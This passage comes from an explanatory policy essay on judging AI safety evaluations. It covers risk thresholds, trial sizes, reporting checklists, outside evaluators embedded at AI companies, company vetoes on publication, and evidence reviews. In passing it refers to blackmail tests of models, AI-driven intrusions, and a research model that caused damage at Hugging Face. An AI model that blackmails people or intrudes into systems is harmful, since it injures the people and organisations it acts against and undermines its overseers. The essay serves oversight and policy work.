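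The main weakness of thresholds is that companies write their own and can rewrite them. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and to reverse a "walk-back" of its commitments to pause. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so Anthropic might describe the change differently. A threshold does little to settle an argument if the company can quietly revise it once a model gets close. Publishing old versions alongside new ones would at least make revisions visible, and a law could set some thresholds.

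A precise threshold also doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. If a blackmail rate mostly reflects how dramatic the test scenario is, agreeing in advance that 50% is alarming gives lawmakers a firm rule based on a poor measure.

### Larger trials, run on a schedule

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author's post for METR. That is comparable to the cost of writing a leading biology benchmark, which the post lists as about $0.4 million in one case and $2.9 million in another. The trial took four people more than a year of focused work, and finding people to run it was a bigger constraint than money.

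The trial was still too small to rule out a doubling in the share of novices who finished the core tasks. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, a little over three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% with a one-sided test. If costs rose in proportion, the larger trial would cost about $6 million. That is cheap compared with the kind of safeguard it would inform, which could be worth up to $200 million a year by the median forecaster's estimate.

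Researchers can also gain statistical power by choosing easier tasks. If 30% of people could complete a task without AI, a trial would need only about 33 people per group for the same chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. But easier tasks may be less like the work an attacker would have to do. A sensible design would include tasks of several difficulties and name the main task beforehand.

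Large trials are too slow to run on every model. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, so they can't run an eight-week trial on each one. The co-author proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quick benchmarks, which companies can run on every model, still predict what people can do.

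This would work only for releases that a company can partly undo, such as a hosted model whose safeguards it can tighten later. For a model with public weights, the evidence has to come before release.

Trials may also understate the danger, because participants take time to learn how to use AI well and other companies may build better tools around a model months after its release. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams develop new weapons would be even harder to run, since experts are scarce and it's hard to define success at something nobody has done before. Still, running the same design twice a year also makes it easier to catch an advocate who quotes only the most convenient trial.

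### Reporting enough for others to check

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting checklist for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, published in August 2025 by researchers from several institutions, including METR and Stanford. Developers who follow it report details such as the exact model tested, how they elicited its abilities, the number of test runs, how human experts scored, and what result would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's confirmation. This partly answers the complaint that biosecurity arguments rest on secret evidence.

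Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped to write the checklist, then applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They found that for 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report included some or all of the required information. Individual tests were documented much less fully. The best-documented tests in the o3 and Claude reports at least partly met 11 of the criteria that applied, and the best in the Gemini report met five of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have shown its conclusions to be wrong.

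These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests no improvement. But OpenAI had used an easier version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later ran both models on their recommended version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI said which format it had used but didn't explain that the easier one could hide progress.

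Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini came out ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. A lawmaker who read only Google DeepMind's report would have learned that Gemini was improving but not how it compared with experts.

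The audit covers the most detailed reports available, but all three predate the checklist, so it provides a baseline and can't show whether the checklist has helped. Reports on less prominent models are often less detailed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65% of 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the documents developers post with their models, covered safety evaluation, often superficially. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found essentially no relationship between a model's popularity and the depth of its governance documentation, which suggests that user demand alone won't improve reporting.

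Several groups want to standardise evaluation reports and may end up competing. *EvalCards* (2025) and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) are separate proposals with nearly the same name, and volunteers maintain the newer one. States that already require summaries of test results could help by specifying a format.

The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues covers only how well developers report a test, so a useless test can get full marks. It also leaves out uplift studies and red-team tests, and its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It therefore doesn't apply to the blackmail tests or the intrusions, which have caused much of the public argument.

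### Letting outsiders see the evidence

A full report still contains only what the company knows and chooses to include. Since the intrusions, AI companies have begun letting independent evaluators work inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator, and only METR has reached the top one, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

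OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's terms, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe the limits in the most detail.

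| Evaluator | What it can see | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | It needs Anthropic's approval |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on models that OpenAI uses only internally stay private |
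| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, over four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Evaluators' right to publish matters as much as their access to the model. Suppose an evaluator would give a safe model a clean report 90% of the time and an unsafe model one 30% of the time. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. Now suppose four such evaluators work independently and the company can block any report it dislikes. The company would have at least one clean report to release for about 76% of unsafe models and almost every safe one, so the ratio falls to about 1.3. A published clean report then gives the public little evidence of safety, even though the evaluators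 are as honest as before.

Readers are less likely to be misled if they know how many evaluations took place, because they can then notice when a report is missing and take that into account. Transluce has promised to say what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said. Both arrangements are useful because they reveal gaps in the evidence.

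The rule about internal models is more worrying, because it would probably have stopped Transluce from publicly reporting results on the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The full findings do go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's management will see them.

Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. *OpenAI's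 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the assessors' team members. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms do require OpenAI to approve Transluce's staff.

Companies have some good reasons to control what evaluators publish. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or describe a weakness before anyone has fixed it, and OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay seems reasonable for a security hole, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company broke its own safety rules, since a delay of a few months could mean the finding is published after a vote it should have informed.

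An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to the company it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in that company. Yet Anthropic plans to evaluate its models with the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. OpenAI is covering only computing costs, equipment and workspace for Transluce's pilot. This arrangement protects Transluce's independence but would be hard to sustain across the industry.

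The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, adds an auditor. The accord is one page long and voluntary, though Trump called its standards "morally binding". It commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", including checks by an external firm and by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, so the auditors may be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. An auditor that reports only to the company won't help legislators or voters interpret evaluation results.

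More access won't remove every ambiguity, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. METR also works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods miss something, both companies' assessments may miss it too.

### Reviewing all the studies together

Neutral reviews address selection among studies, which better individual tests can't fix. In the earlier invented case of ten small trials, each has a 17% chance of finding a significant benefit if AI doubles novices' success and about a 2.5% chance if it does nothing. Suppose two trials find a benefit and eight don't.

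A reviewer who sees all ten can calculate that two significant results are about 13 times as probable if AI doubles success as if it has no effect. If none of the ten had found a benefit, the ratio would be about 0.2, which is decent evidence for no effect over a doubling.

The International AI Safety Report is the best-known attempt at this kind of review for AI. Its breadth makes it harder to claim that its studies were picked to suit one government or company. For a legislator with an hour to read, it is a better starting point than two opposing witnesses.

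But reviewers can only include the results they know about, and companies don't publish everything. Registering trials before they start would help here too, because reviewers could see which ones had no published results. Reviews are also slow compared with AI development, so a panel may carefully summarise tests of models that are no longer in use. Averaging can also hide real differences between studies. If a review combined the Active Site trial with the computer-based study into one estimate of "uplift", that estimate would not accurately describe the effect on either laboratory work or desk work.

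### When the dispute isn't about evidence

The strongest reason to doubt all these remedies is that many policy positions don't rest on test results. A better test wouldn't have settled the House of Lords exchange, for example. The biosecurity forecasters did move closer to agreement after seeing the Active Site results, but they weren't trying to pass a bill or sell a product.

The earlier threshold rule can account for differences in values. Suppose two senators agree that a danger has a 10% chance of being real and that a law would prevent a loss of 20 if it is. One rates the law's downsides at 1, so her threshold is 5% and she votes for it. The other cares more about limiting government power and rates the downsides at 4, so his threshold is 20% and he votes against it, even though they agree on the facts.

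Evidence could still bring the two sides together if it pushed the probability above 20% or below 5%. From 10%, that takes a likelihood ratio of more than about 2.3 or less than about 0.5, which a good experiment can easily provide but most of the disputed results can't. So the doubt that evidence can settle the disagreement is justified for people whose thresholds are very far apart, and for people who would keep their position at any probability because their income or their party depends on it. It is too pessimistic about everyone else. Clearer evidence also helps when it doesn't change anyone's position, because once both sides accept the result, they have to argue openly about costs and power.

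### A checklist for quoting or hearing a test result

- Which model did the testers use, when, and with its safeguards on or off?
- What are the raw counts? "Four of 77 people" is harder to misread than "5.2%".
- What did the comparison group do? If there wasn't one, the result can't show how much difference the AI made.
- How often would a safe model have produced the same result? How often would a dangerous one?
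- Did the testers say beforehand what would count as alarming or reassuring?
- What else did the same testers find, and could anyone have stopped them from publishing it?
- Does the footnote lead to an experiment, or to another document that cites one?
- Would the opposite result have changed your position? If it wouldn't, argue for the position on its real grounds.
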